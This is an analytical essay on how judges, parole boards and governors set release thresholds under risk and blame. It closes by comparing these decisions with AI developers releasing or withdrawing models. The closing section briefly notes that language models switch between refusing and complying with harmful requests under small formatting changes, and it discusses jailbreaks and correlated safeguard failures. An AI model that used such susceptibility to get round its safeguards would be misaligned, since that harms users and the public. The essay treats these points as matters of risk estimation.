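Extra caution protects the public only if judges detain the right people. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measured how well judges choose, using 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges handled in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and, separately, for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detaining anyone with a 6 for new arrests, about 16% of defendants. Judges could override its recommendations. They released 54% of the defendants it recommended detaining, and 12% of those it recommended releasing stayed in jail.

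A judge may override the algorithm because they have a different threshold for release or a different view of who is dangerous. Angelova and colleagues separated these two explanations by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 84.5% of defendants, and 17% of those released then miss court or get arrested. The researchers compare that group with the 84.5% of defendants who have the lowest risk scores. If 13.8% of the low-risk group would have missed court or been arrested, the judge's choices have added 3.2 percentage points of misconduct. Leniency can't explain the gap, because the judge and the algorithm would release the same number of people.

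The judge detained some of the people in the comparison group, so nobody observed whether they would have committed misconduct if released. Angelova and colleagues estimated this by using the fact that the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, and their defendants' behaviour shows roughly what would happen if every judge did so. For each score, the researchers plotted the judges' misconduct rates against their release rates, drew a straight line through the points and extended it to 100% release. This gave an estimated misconduct rate of 13.8% for everyone the algorithm recommended releasing and 14.7% for all defendants. Repeating this at other cut-off scores produced a curve showing how the algorithm would perform at any release rate.

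An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. On average, the judges' choices raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% of judges would have done better by choosing at random, but that figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points.

The results were similar when the researchers counted only violent offences, which judges may care more about preventing than missed court dates. When the researchers weighted offences by their cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. A judge's performance also carried over from the first half of their cases to the second, so it can't all have been luck.

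Judges' release rates ranged from just above 70% to over 95%, but the people released by stricter judges were no less likely to commit misconduct. Across the city, 83% of defendants were released and 15.9% of them committed misconduct, or about 13.2 of every hundred defendants. If releasing all hundred would have raised that number to 14.7, as extrapolation suggests, then jailing the other 17 prevented misconduct by only one or two of them. Their risk would have been about 9%, lower than that of the people released. The 9% figure is very uncertain because a small error in the 14.7 estimate changes it a lot. It also reflects more than the judges' opinions, since some of the 17 were in jail because they could not pay bail.

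### What caution costs in New York

As discussed earlier, Laqueur and Copus found that New York's parole board could have released many more people without raising the arrest rate among parolees. They also estimated how much crime the board could have prevented by releasing the same number of people but choosing those with the lowest predicted risk. In 2015, 33% of parolees were rearrested within three years, including 6% for a violent felony. If the board had released the lowest-risk prisoners instead, those rates could have been as low as 10% and 2%. Even if refused prisoners were twice as dangerous as the model predicted, the rates would have been 17% and 3%.

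Releasing more people at the same arrest rate leads to more arrests. If 6% of those released commit a violent felony, that is about 1.2 people when the board releases 20 of every hundred applicants and about 2.9 when it releases 49. If the board had refused the extra 29, some of the additional crimes would still have happened later, because most refused prisoners eventually get out, but others might not have happened at all. A board could reasonably decide that 29 more releases were worth that risk, but it couldn't decide this from the arrest rate alone.

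The main objection to the study is that a commissioner may notice something alarming in an interview that none of the model's 91 variables records. Laqueur and Copus looked for signs of this in people who had a second hearing after being refused parole. If hidden facts had ruined their chances the first time, the board should have refused nearly all of them again. Instead, it released 24% at the second hearing, compared with the average 20% chance of parole that a model of the board's behaviour gave them at the first, based on the recorded facts. This is weak evidence, since the hearings were usually two years apart and some prisoners may have changed.

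After critical press coverage in 2016 and the appointment of new commissioners, the board released 31% of applicants in 2017, compared with about 20% in earlier years. This allowed a better test of the model's predictions, because some of those parolees would previously have stayed in prison. The model predicted that 15% of the 2017 group would be rearrested within a year, and 17.6% were. Violent arrests matched the prediction of 3%. If the whole difference in rearrests came from the additional parolees, they were about 50% riskier than the model predicted. Board members may have noticed some danger that the data missed, but the study's most cautious estimates already allow for twice the predicted risk.

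Fear of blame does not explain all of the harm. A board that feared every failed release equally would release fewer people, but it would still choose the safest. In New York, the prisoners the board released and refused had similar predicted risks. The board seems to have given more weight to the seriousness of the original crime. Like the paroled murderers discussed earlier, parolees convicted of manslaughter, sexual offences or first-degree robbery had low rearrest rates, while those convicted of third-degree robbery or possessing stolen property had higher ones.

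Fear of blame could produce this pattern if a paroled murderer who kills again causes a bigger scandal than a paroled burglar who kills. The board would then accept less risk from murderers, even when the harm to a future victim is the same. A belief that murderers deserve longer sentences would have the same effect. Laqueur and Copus can't separate these two explanations, and they note that the board may also be poor at assessing risk. But a belief about what murderers deserve gives a board no reason to become stricter in the week after someone else's parolee commits a crime.

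### Learning, vivid cases and blame

In the bail study, Angelova and colleagues tested how judges act after that kind of shock. They identified the first time each judge heard the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another violent first-degree felony while on pretrial release. The judge hearing the new case was usually not the one who had released that person. The researchers then tracked the judge's decisions about unrelated defendants over the four shifts before and after, and compared them with those of judges who had not had such a case. They adjusted for the defendants' characteristics, the timing of the shift and each judge's usual leniency.

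Release rates fell by 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts (standard error 1.7). The fall was largest in the second shift, and the rate was back to normal by the fourth. Judges who performed worse than the algorithm accounted for the change. Their release rate fell by 5.6 points, while the rate for the better judges rose by a negligible 0.2.

Angelova and colleagues call their evidence on why some judges do better "suggestive", with good reason. The random assignment of cases lets them measure how well judges choose, but better judges may also differ from the others in ways that affect how they react. The division into groups is also rough, because the better group includes every judge whose estimated chance of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%, even a judge at 80%. Each group's estimate has a standard error of 2.2 points, so if the estimates are independent, the 5.8-point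 difference between them falls just short of statistical significance. The drop for judges as a whole is much better established than the claim that skilled judges avoid it.

The study provides little evidence on whether the judges learned something useful from the shocking case. If they had, the people they newly detained should have been riskier than average, and the misconduct rate among those still released should have fallen. It fell by only 0.1 points, with a standard error of 2.5. Even if the newly detained defendants had been twice as risky as average, the rate would have dropped by only about one point, which the study could not have detected.

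The other results are harder to explain as learning. Most of the extra detentions were of defendants the algorithm rated as low risk. Release rates dropped by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than one point for white defendants, although another person's arrest is no evidence about either group. The effect also faded within four shifts, and a judge who had learned something about risk would have no reason to forget it that quickly. By the four tests, the reaction was too large and too broad and treated similar defendants differently, though it did not last.

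None of this proves that the judges feared blame. Angelova and colleagues think a recent, vivid case made the judges overestimate crime by released defendants, an error psychologists call the availability heuristic. The judges had usually not released the defendant in that case, so nobody could blame them for it. Seeing a colleague's decision go wrong might still have made them worry about their own, and the study can't rule that out.

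Evidence from Kentucky comes closer to isolating the effect of blame. Judges there already saw risk scores before June 2011, according to Plausibly Exogenous' *Algorithmic Help* (2023), a newsletter summary of the research. From that month, they also received explicit recommendations for defendants whose scores were below a cut-off. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) found that recommending leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. The judges had gained no new facts about the defendants, so they probably weren't responding to new information about individual risk. Albright's interpretation is that they could now point to the recommendation if a decision turned out badly.

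That reading is plausible, but some judges may instead have taken the recommendation as expert guidance on what a score meant, or as a sign of what their superiors wanted. The result does show that a threshold can move towards release when the evidence about defendants stays the same. Whether the new threshold was better depends on how much each of the two errors harms the public, and we can't work that out from the size of the change.

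A sharper test would compare a publicized failure with an equally serious one that the press ignored. A board that is learning about risk should respond similarly to both if its members know the facts of each, whereas one that fears blame should respond mainly to the publicized failure, with the strongest response from members named in the newspapers. A vivid case could influence a member either way, even when nobody could trace the release back to them. If the board is learning, a long run of successful releases should also make it less strict.

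Researchers could separate risk estimates from thresholds more directly if board members wrote down each prisoner's estimated risk before voting. Learning would then change the estimates, while fear of blame would lead members to refuse more prisoners with the same estimate. A member who feared blame might write down a higher estimate to justify a refusal, so researchers would also have to compare the estimates with later arrests.

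## Elections, vetoes and full prisons as pressures on release

Release decisions can change even when no one released has recently committed a terrible crime. Some judges become harsher as an election approaches, and a state may release people early when its prisons are full. Neither an election date nor a full prison is evidence of how dangerous a prisoner is, though a full prison makes it harder to keep someone locked up.

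### Judges facing re-election

In 39 American states, trial judges must win votes to keep their jobs. Huber and Gordon (2004), in *Accountability and Coercion*, studied 22,095 sentences that Pennsylvania judges gave for aggravated assault, robbery and rape in the 1990s. They measured the minimum term that a prisoner must serve before parole. Pennsylvania judges set this term at sentencing, so they control when release becomes possible, although sentencing is not itself a release decision.

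Pennsylvania judges face a yes-or-no vote every ten years, with no opponent. Different judges face it in different years, so Huber and Gordon could separate the effect of an approaching election from statewide changes in sentencing. They also adjusted for the sentence that state guidelines recommended, the number of charges, any guilty plea and the defendant's age, sex and race. Judges about to face the voters set minimum sentences about three to four months longer than judges at the start of a term. The median minimum sentence was 12 months. The lower estimate comes from comparing each judge's sentences at different times, so differences between strict and lenient judges can't explain it. Across all the cases, the effect added 1,818 to 2,705 years of prison, roughly 4% to 6% of the total.

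Huber and Gordon argue that voters know almost nothing about trial judges, so a single publicized case can decide how they vote. The punishment in that case will nearly always look too light. A Chicago judge, for example, lost an election in 1986 after acquitting a defendant accused of attacking a police officer. Even a judge who is stricter than local voters therefore has little to gain by sentencing more leniently before an election.

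Berdejó and Yuchtman (2012), in *Crime, Punishment, and Politics*, found a similar pattern in Washington State, where judges run every four years and can face challengers. They looked at 18,447 sentences for assault, murder, rape and robbery between 1995 and 2006. Sentences were 6.8 months longer at the end of a judge's electoral cycle than at the beginning, about 10% of the average, and fell sharply afterward. Judges also went above the recommended range 50% more often at the end of the cycle.

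Berdejó and Yuchtman checked whether the cases were more serious before elections. Defendants sentenced shortly before and shortly after the end of an electoral cycle had similar criminal records and recommended sentences. Sentences showed no cycle for retiring judges in their final term or for less serious crimes. Sentences in neighbouring Oregon, where judges run on a different schedule, did not follow the Washington pattern.

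Elections don't have this effect everywhere. Dippel and Poyker (2019), in *How Common are Electoral Cycles in Criminal Sentencing?*, applied the same analysis to ten states and confirmed a cycle in only three: Pennsylvania, Washington and North Carolina. Their estimates were precise enough to rule one out in Georgia, Minnesota and Kentucky, but were inconclusive for Alabama, Colorado and Tennessee. Virginia, which appoints its judges, showed no significant cycle. Dippel and Poyker think the difference depends on how competitive the elections are. That is plausible, but ten states are few, and Washington fits imperfectly. Berdejó and Yuchtman found that only 39 of the 456 times a sitting judge there filed for re-election led to a contested primary, though the possibility of a challenger may be enough to produce a cycle.

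According to *Prosecutor Politics* (2021), more people enter prison in years when the local district attorney is up for election, but this effect shrank between 1986 and 2006 as American opinion on punishment softened.

In national surveys between 1972 and 2006, which Berdejó and Yuchtman cite, 83% of respondents said their local courts were not harsh enough. If judges ought to listen to voters, this could justify a permanent increase in sentences, but not one that disappears after an election. What voters want may also depend on how they learn about a case. Huber and Gordon describe an experiment in which nearly everyone who read a newspaper account of a sentence wanted a harsher one. Among people who read a fuller account of the court proceedings, far fewer thought the sentence too lenient.

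### Willie Horton and prison furloughs

In 1988 a prisoner's crimes became an issue in a presidential election. William Horton was serving life without parole for murder in Massachusetts when he failed to return from a furlough, a weekend's leave from prison, in June 1986. The following April, in Maryland, he raped a woman and attacked her fiancé. Massachusetts ended furloughs for first-degree murderers in the spring of 1988. That autumn a group supporting George H. W. Bush ran a television advertisement about "Willie" Horton against Bush's opponent, Michael Dukakis, the governor of Massachusetts. Bush's own campaign ran another about furloughs that did not name Horton.

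Until then, prison officials across the country had widely accepted and used furloughs, and the Massachusetts programme had a good record, according to Marquette University Law School's *New Research Suggests Potential of Prison Furloughs*. Afterwards, states cut their programmes sharply. Research on furloughs dwindled too, leaving officials with little new evidence on whether the cuts were wise.

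The first step in Massachusetts was fairly narrow. A prisoner who will never be released has a strong reason not to come back from a weekend at home. Someone with three months left to serve has much less reason to run, so Horton's escape was weak grounds for ending that person's leave.

Canada continued to grant prisoners temporary absences. A 2017 study by Helmus and Ternes, summarized by Marquette University Law School, covered more than 27,000 prisoners released there between 2005 and 2011. Those who had been allowed out temporarily had almost 20% lower odds of returning to custody for a new offence, after adjustment for criminal history and other known risk factors. Officials chose who got leave, so part of the difference may be due to their choosing safer prisoners. But if furloughs caused any of the difference, the states that cut them to prevent another Horton case have probably had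 some crimes that furloughs would have prevented.

### California's governors and their vetoes

In November 1988 California's voters gave their governor the power to reverse the parole board when it approved the release of a convicted murderer. As of 2011, only four other states had given their governors similar power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tug-of-war over parole for convicted killers arises from twist in California law* (2011). California's next four governors used the power very differently, according to figures from the governor's office reported in Egelko's *Brown paroles more lifers than did predecessors* (2011).

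| Governor | Period | Share of the board's releases the governor allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Pete Wilson | 1991–99 | 73% |
| Gray Davis | 1999–2003 | 2% |
| Arnold Schwarzenegger | 2003–11 | 30% |
| Jerry Brown | early 2011 | 81% |

Later state figures reported by CBS News are close to these for the last two governors. Schwarzenegger allowed 27% of 2,050 releases, and Brown allowed 82% of 1,590.

Risk is a poor explanation for the change from Wilson to Davis. The board had already judged all of these prisoners suitable for release. The prisoners it approved under Davis would have had to be far more dangerous than those it had approved a few years earlier for danger alone to account for a fall from 73% to 2%. The Los Angeles Times reports that Davis released nine of 371, which makes it unlikely that he was using the veto to separate safe cases from dangerous ones.

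The change from Schwarzenegger to Brown is harder to interpret because the legal standard also changed. Before 2008 the board could refuse parole solely because the crime was serious. That year the state's Supreme Court ruled that a refusal needed evidence of current danger, according to the California prison department's *Parole Grant Trends for Long-Term Offenders*. Schwarzenegger spent almost five of his seven years in office under the old standard. Brown's spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (2013) that in 2011 courts had reconsidered 144 of Schwarzenegger's reversals and overturned 106. Prisoners with strong cases were probably the most likely to sue, so a smaller share of his other reversals may have been unlawful. Still, the law clearly accounts for part of the difference.

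Lower risk among the approved prisoners probably doesn't explain why Brown blocked a much smaller share of them. The board approved the release of 670 prisoners with life sentences in 2012, compared with about 1,800 in the three decades before the 2008 ruling. When a board approves many more people, it usually has to accept some it would once have considered too risky.

Few of those released were convicted of new crimes. The California Board of Parole Hearings' *2025 Report of Significant Events* (2026) covers 6,220 people whom the board paroled from life sentences, for murder and other crimes, and who left prison between mid-2011 and mid-2020. Within three years, 166 (2.7%) were convicted of a new crime and 30 (0.5%) of a felony against a person. By the formula in the first section, a governor who refuses to release someone with a 0.5% risk of such a felony treats a wrongful release as about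 200 times as bad as a wrongful hold. The figures leave out crimes that never led to a conviction and people whose release the governors blocked, who may have been more dangerous. Even if the true risk were four times as high, refusal would imply a ratio of about 50 to one.

A veto can also rest on facts about a particular prisoner that bear on current risk. For example, one decision in the California Governor's Office's *Executive Report on Parole 2025* (2026) discusses the prisoner's leadership of a prison gang and misconduct as recent as 2024. A governor who relied on facts like these would block some releases, but the number of vetoes should not depend so heavily on who holds the office.

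Veto counts can mislead when the number of approvals is changing. *Governor Gavin Newsom reversed 46 parole grants* (Scott, 2019) reports that Newsom, Brown's successor, had blocked 46 releases of convicted murderers by October 2019. Brown had blocked 28 in 2018 and 133 in 2014. But the board's annual approvals doubled from 592 in 2013 to 1,184 in 2019, so the same number of vetoes meant a smaller share of approvals. By 2025 approvals had fallen to 832. The board's grant rate fell from 35% in 2023 to 31% in 2024 and 24% in 2025, although its decisions still tracked its psychologists' risk ratings. In 2025 it paroled 53% of prisoners rated low risk, 25% of those rated moderate and 1% of those rated high.

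### The price of a cell

Crowding and tight budgets favour release. In the earlier example, a wrongful hold costs 1 unit and a wrongful release costs 9, so the threshold is 10%. That leaves out the prison cell, which costs the same whether or not the person in it is dangerous. If cells are so scarce that each is worth another unit, release is the better choice when

*p* × 9 < (1 − *p*) × 1 + 1,

which means when *p* is below 20%. The prisoners are no safer than before, but keeping one of them now means sending someone else home or putting both in worse conditions.

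A higher threshold can therefore be justified when prisons are full, as long as it reflects the actual shortage of space and is lowered again when there is room. An election offers no such justification, because it changes the consequences of a decision for the judge but not for the public. Commercial pressure similarly increases the losses from holding back an AI model, but much of that loss falls on the developer.

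American states felt this pressure strongly after the 2008 financial crisis. Kuziemko's *How Should Inmates Be Released from Prison?* reports that state and federal governments were spending nearly $60 billion a year on prisons, and that in 2009 releases exceeded admissions for the first time since at least 1980. Some states widened eligibility for parole. In 2011 the US Supreme Court upheld an order that California reduce its prison population to 137.5% of design capacity. Prison Legal News notes that some people credit overcrowding for the rise in releases of prisoners serving life sentences in California. It is hard to tell how much crowding contributed, because the new legal standard and Brown's election came at about the same time.

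### Georgia's emergency release

In 1981, Georgia released hundreds of prisoners early to make room, and Kuziemko used the episode to test how well the state's parole board judged risk. Such a test is normally very difficult. If a board keeps one prisoner for 10 months and another for 18, and both turn out equally likely to return to prison, the board may have failed to notice any difference between them. Or the second prisoner may have been more dangerous at first, and the extra eight months reduced the risk to the same level. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher needs people whose release dates the board did not choose.

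In March 1981 the governor ordered the prison system to free several hundred beds so that overcrowded local jails could transfer inmates. Officials listed nonviolent prisoners by the release dates the board had already set. On 18 March they released prisoners in that order until there was enough space, reaching those whose dates were about a year away. Some prisoners got out a few days early and others many months early. Two people might both have served six months, although the board had wanted one to serve seven and the other twelve. The time someone had served by 18 March depended largely on when their sentence had started.

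Kuziemko followed 519 of these prisoners for three years, and 36% returned to prison. Among people who had served the same time, the chance of return was about 3.6 percentage points higher for each extra month the board had recommended, so the board had picked out the riskier prisoners. Among people with the same recommended term, each extra month served lowered the chance of return by about 3.3 points. The two effects nearly cancel out, so the board seems to have given riskier prisoners roughly enough extra time that everyone would have left with similar risks if they had stayed until the planned date.

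The board's recommendations predicted who would return to prison even among the 106 prisoners who all had 36-month sentences, so the courts' sentencing had not already captured these differences in risk. The recommendations also remained predictive after Kuziemko adjusted for age, offence, criminal record and employment, which means the board was using information beyond those facts.

In a later and much larger sample, Kuziemko checked how well recorded facts such as age and criminal history predicted return to prison. These facts should be weaker predictors if the board had already used them to set release dates. They were weaker when the board was free to choose the date than when the law forced it to release someone near the earliest or latest date allowed. They still had some predictive power, which suggests that the board missed or ignored some useful information.

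This is the strongest evidence that a parole board can apply a consistent release threshold, but the 1981 prisoners were all nonviolent and most had short sentences. The true value behind the 3.6-point estimate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 6. Equal risk at release also doesn't show that the board had chosen the right level of risk. New York's board, as described earlier, did much worse with a more serious group of cases. Georgia's own board treated Muslim prisoners more harshly after 9/11, so a board that handles routine cases well can still react badly to a shock.

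Prisoners freed in the emergency release left 3.8 months early on average. If each month of early release raises the share returning to prison by 3.3 percentage points, that would mean an increase of about 13 points, or 65 people out of 519. Kuziemko's estimate from a later group of more than 17,000 prisoners is only 1.3 points a month, which would mean about 25 people. Whether freeing the beds was worth the additional returns to prison depends partly on how bad conditions in the jails were.

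### When Georgia took parole away

In 1997 Georgia's prison department announced that people convicted of certain crimes, mostly assault and robbery, would have to serve at least 90% of their sentences. The department acted because legislators were threatening to pass a law that would do the same. Kuziemko doesn't mention a particular crime that prompted the policy. It applied to convictions from the start of 1998 and lasted until 2006, when a state court struck it down.

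Most of these prisoners had already been serving close to 90% of their sentences, so the average time in prison rose by only about two months, but they lost the chance of getting out much earlier. Kuziemko compared the affected prisoners with people convicted of other crimes, before and after the change. The share of affected prisoners who returned to prison within three years rose by about 6.5 percentage points relative to the others, although the extra two months should have reduced it slightly. The average for the whole sample was 22%.

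The affected prisoners also completed about 0.13 fewer rehabilitation programmes a year than expected, compared with an average of just under 0.6. They broke prison rules more often, although that result is clear only when Kuziemko excludes the 2% of prisoners with the most violations. The programme figures are less reliable because prisons' reporting improved over the same years. The results suggest that prisoners work harder to reduce their own risk when a board might reward them for it.

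A rule that looks cautious can therefore make the public less safe. Kuziemko estimates that extending Georgia's rule to every crime would have increased the state's prison population by about 10% and increased crime. This estimate assumes that other prisoners would have reacted in the same way, which the study could not test.

### Bail law in Victoria and New York

In January 2017 James Gargasoulas drove a car into pedestrians on Bourke Street in Melbourne, Australia, killing six people. A volunteer bail justice had released him six days earlier over police objections. Victoria's state government made a narrow change in response, extending magistrates' sittings into the night so that fewer serious cases would go to volunteers.

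The government also made bail harder to get for a much wider group. Under laws that took effect in 2018, more defendants had to justify their release, some by showing "exceptional circumstances". That test could apply even to someone accused of shoplifting while on bail for another minor offence. The Bourke Street attack provided almost no evidence about the danger shoplifters pose, so this part of the response was too broad.

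In January 2020 Veronica Nelson, an Aboriginal woman held on charges related to shoplifting, died in a Melbourne prison days after a magistrate refused her bail. A coroner concluded in 2023 that her death was preventable and strongly criticized the 2018 bail laws. Unlike most wrongful detentions, hers gave the public a named victim and an official finding. Parliament relaxed the laws later that year, mainly for minor offences, and the changes took effect in March 2024.

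The easing lasted about a year. By early 2025 newspapers often reported burglaries and car thefts by teenagers, some of them on bail, and in February the governing Labor party saw a large swing against it in a by-election in Werribee, on the edge of Melbourne. In March the government passed tougher laws that required courts to put community safety first and dropped the principle that courts should jail children awaiting trial only as a last resort. A second law later that year set a harder bail test for people accused of repeating crimes such as home invasion and carjacking. The new rules targeted serious and repeat offending more than the 2018 rules had, but one year was little time to learn how the easing had affected crime.

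New York, by contrast, began by loosening its bail rules, with a 2019 law that ended cash bail for most misdemeanours and nonviolent felonies from January 2020. After news coverage of people arrested again soon after their release, legislators amended the law in April 2020 and again in 2022 and 2023. They widened the range of cases in which judges could set bail, then removed a requirement to choose the least restrictive conditions in serious cases. All three rounds made detention easier but left most of the original reform in place, whereas Victoria has tightened its law, loosened it and tightened it again.

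When rules swing back and forth, people with the same record and the same charge are treated differently depending on the month of their hearing, as defendants in Washington are depending on the date of an election. A rule that tightens after every scandal and never loosens treats people more evenly at any one time, but it can become far stricter than the evidence supports, even if each step is small. To tell the two patterns apart, researchers need to compare times when the pressure is similar. For example, if sentences in Washington were longer after each election than after the previous one, that would show a lasting increase as well as a cycle.

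## Where releasing prisoners resembles releasing AI models and where it does not

Parole boards and AI developers face similar pressures, but a developer can learn much more from a single failure. Parole boards have sometimes reacted to one notorious crime far more strongly than the evidence supported. An AI developer that reacts just as strongly to one failure may be right, because every user of the model depends on the same system that failed.

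### What the decisions have in common

A parole board and an AI developer both have to predict behaviour in conditions they can't fully reproduce beforehand. A prisoner who follows the rules inside may not do so outside, and a model that refuses dangerous requests in a test may comply when a user words them differently. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which small changes in formatting made leading language models switch between refusing harmful requests and complying with them 5–20% of the time. Aviation standards allow a critical function such as flight control to fail at most once in a billion hours, but the paper points out that no major AI law or framework gives a number for acceptable risk. An AI developer, like a parole board, therefore has to judge for itself how much risk to accept.

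Wrongful releases are easier to see than wrongful holds in both settings, though the difference is probably smaller for AI. If a developer holds back a model and a rival releases a similar one, the developer can see roughly what would have happened. Parole boards rarely have such a comparison.

A parole board can at least blame the parolee for a new crime, because the parolee chose to commit it. When an AI model causes harm, people may blame the model, the user or the company, and research on whom they blame is mixed. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) reviews studies in which people blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers for accidents. It also describes an experiment in which 513 participants blamed an AI for a harmful decision less than they blamed a person or a corporation.

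*Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) reports how 219 participants judged human experts who worked with AI. When the expert failed, participants trusted the expert less, but their trust in the AI did not change significantly. The researchers did not test whether the two effects differed, so this is weak evidence that the human takes the blame. Still, an executive who approves a release can't count on the public to blame the software.

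### One flaw in every copy

Releasing an AI model differs from releasing prisoners because all of the model's users use the same trained system, whereas each parolee is a different person. Whatever made the model fail for one user may therefore make it fail for others.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that its new model has a serious flaw. If it does, there is a 50% chance of a serious failure in any given month. If it doesn't, the chance is 1%, because even a sound model occasionally fails. The model then fails in its first month. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a flaw is now

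(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 0.005 / 0.0149,

or about 34%. The chance of another failure next month has risen from 1.5% to 17%. In the earlier parole example, one more failure moved the estimate only from 2.0% to 2.1%. A developer with a threshold of 10% should now withdraw the model, even though it is no more cautious than it was before. If the model stayed in use and failed again the next month, the probability of a flaw would reach 96%.

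The result depends on how rarely a sound model fails. If sound models had a 10% chance of failing each month, a single failure would raise the probability of a flaw only to about 5%. If that failure followed five months without one, the probability would be less than 2%. But a clean record is reassuring only if users were already doing the things that expose the flaw. Months without a failure are little evidence that a model will resist a newly invented jailbreak, and everyone who learns the jailbreak can try it on the same model.

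A 34% chance of a flaw also means that the model is probably sound, so the developer should investigate quickly. Its engineers can give the model the same request thousands of times and see how often it fails, whereas a parole board can't recreate the circumstances of a crime to see whether the parolee would commit it again. A large reaction is therefore easier to justify for AI than for parole, but harder to prolong once the engineers have an answer.

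Other companies' models may share the flaw. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* describes researchers' conjecture that some people would get bad outcomes from many systems at once, because developers rely on the same datasets and underlying models. For example, a second company's model might have a 1% chance of a serious flaw, but a 50% chance if the first company's model has one. After the first model fails, the chance that the second is flawed rises to about 17%. If the two models have nothing in common, it stays at 1%. A failure can therefore justify a reaction across several companies, but only if there is some reason to think their models share the problem.

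### Revenue, recalls and outdated records

A parole board earns nothing by releasing someone, whereas an AI developer loses sales when it holds a model back. Take the usual example, in which a wrongful release costs the public 9 units and a wrongful hold costs 1, so the threshold should be 10%. Holding the model back also costs the developer 2 units of revenue, whether or not the model is safe. If rivals would pick up those sales, the public loses nothing more. The developer will nevertheless prefer release when

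*p* × 9 < (1 − *p*) × 1 + 2,

which means whenever the risk is below 30%. If a scandal then frightens it into using a 10% threshold, outsiders may see panic, but the developer has only moved to where it should have been. Profit therefore makes a large tightening easier to justify. The same scandal would push a parole board that already refuses too many people even further from the right threshold. Not every developer starts out too lenient, though. One that fears lawsuits might be too strict despite the lost sales.

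Releasing a model also differs from releasing a prisoner in how easily the decision can be reversed. A parole board can send people back to prison only one at a time. A hosted model runs on the developer's own computers, so the developer can withdraw it, change it or block certain requests for all users at once. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who has downloaded them can keep using it.

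Suspending a hosted model for a week does little harm compared with imprisoning someone unnecessarily for a year, so a fast and drastic response is easier to defend for AI models, though keeping a model offline after a successful repair is not. Suspension can't undo past harm, and a patch may stop one jailbreak without fixing the underlying weakness.

Developers who publish a model's weights have to exercise most of their caution before release, because nobody can recall the model afterwards. If this makes a flaw ten times as harmful, a wrongful release does 90 units of harm instead of 9, and the threshold falls from 10% to about 1%. A later failure may justify a strong reaction to the next model with similar training, but new restrictions from the developer will have little effect on copies already in circulation.

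Old records are also less useful for AI than for parole. Next year's parole applicants will probably resemble this year's, but a developer's next model may be able to do things its predecessors could not. If a developer decides that 1,000 past cases with older models are worth as much as 50 with the new one, a single new failure changes its estimate much more, as it did for the parole board with a short record. This justifies a larger reaction to failures of the new model. It also means that years without trouble from weaker models are a poor reason to relax, and a restriction adopted for one model needs a new justification for the next.

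### Harms with no failure record

Parole boards have records of thousands of releases, including some that ended in murder. AI developers have no such record for the worst harms they worry about, such as a model helping someone start a pandemic. A hundred releases without a catastrophe can't rule out a 3% risk per release, because at that rate there would still be about a 5% chance of getting through all 100 without one.

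That threshold is far too high for a catastrophe. If wrongly releasing a model were 10,000 times as bad as wrongly holding it back, the threshold would be about 0.01%. Showing from the record alone that the risk was below that level would take about 30,000 comparable releases without a catastrophe.

A near miss may be much of the evidence a developer has about the risk of a catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe can happen only if three safeguards fail at the same time, and the developer believes that each fails independently in 1% of dangerous attempts. The estimated chance that an attempt gets past all three is one in a million. Then an attempt gets past two safeguards before the third stops it, and engineers discover that those two rely on the same faulty filter, so they always fail together. The estimate rises a hundredfold, to one in 10,000, although nobody was hurt. A strong reaction to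 a harmless event can therefore be in proportion to the change in estimated risk. A parole board can learn from many actual outcomes, so it would usually have less reason to change its policy because one parolee nearly committed a murder.

A near miss can also be reassuring. If two safeguards fail for unrelated reasons and a third works as designed, the earlier risk estimate may still be roughly right. Fear of blame makes evidence about near misses harder to collect, because a company that publishes them can look more dangerous than one that hides them.

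### Do people generalize more from AI failures?

A developer may come under pressure after a rival's failure even if its own model is sound. The amount of pressure depends partly on whether the public treats one AI failure as evidence about all AI systems.

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies, most of them on failures in government services, with 3,724 participants in total. In one experiment, participants read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care had dropped from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make similar mistakes in Kentucky. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. With similar stories, the gap was about the same in a nationally representative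 sample (4.81 against 4.30) and among people with a background in technology (5.30 against 4.78).

Participants may have believed from the start that algorithms make more mistakes, so Longoni and colleagues told participants in another experiment that, on average, 35–40% of benefit calculations were wrong. The gap was still 0.67 points. Participants also saw algorithms as more similar to one another than people are, which statistically accounted for about 70% of the gap. Their knowledge of AI made no detectable difference.

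The gap nearly vanished when participants read that different contractors had trained the states' algorithms and that the algorithms had little in common. The ratings were then 4.64 for the algorithm and 4.45 for the person, not a significant difference. That description nearly gave participants the right answer, but the result suggests that they can limit their reaction when they know how systems differ. Human oversight had a similar effect. Participants rated an algorithm 5.39 when it worked alone but 4.30 when it assisted a person who made the final decision.

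Longoni and colleagues argue that government algorithms are unlikely to resemble each other, because agencies hire different contractors or build their own. Participants were probably generalizing too much about these systems, but generalizing from one chatbot to another could be right if both run on the same underlying model.

Other experiments broadly agree. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* reports four experiments in which people generalized more from AI errors than from comparable human ones, apparently because they thought AI was inflexible and couldn't learn from mistakes. *One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) found that one algorithm's poor performance puts people off unrelated algorithms, according to a summary in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026).

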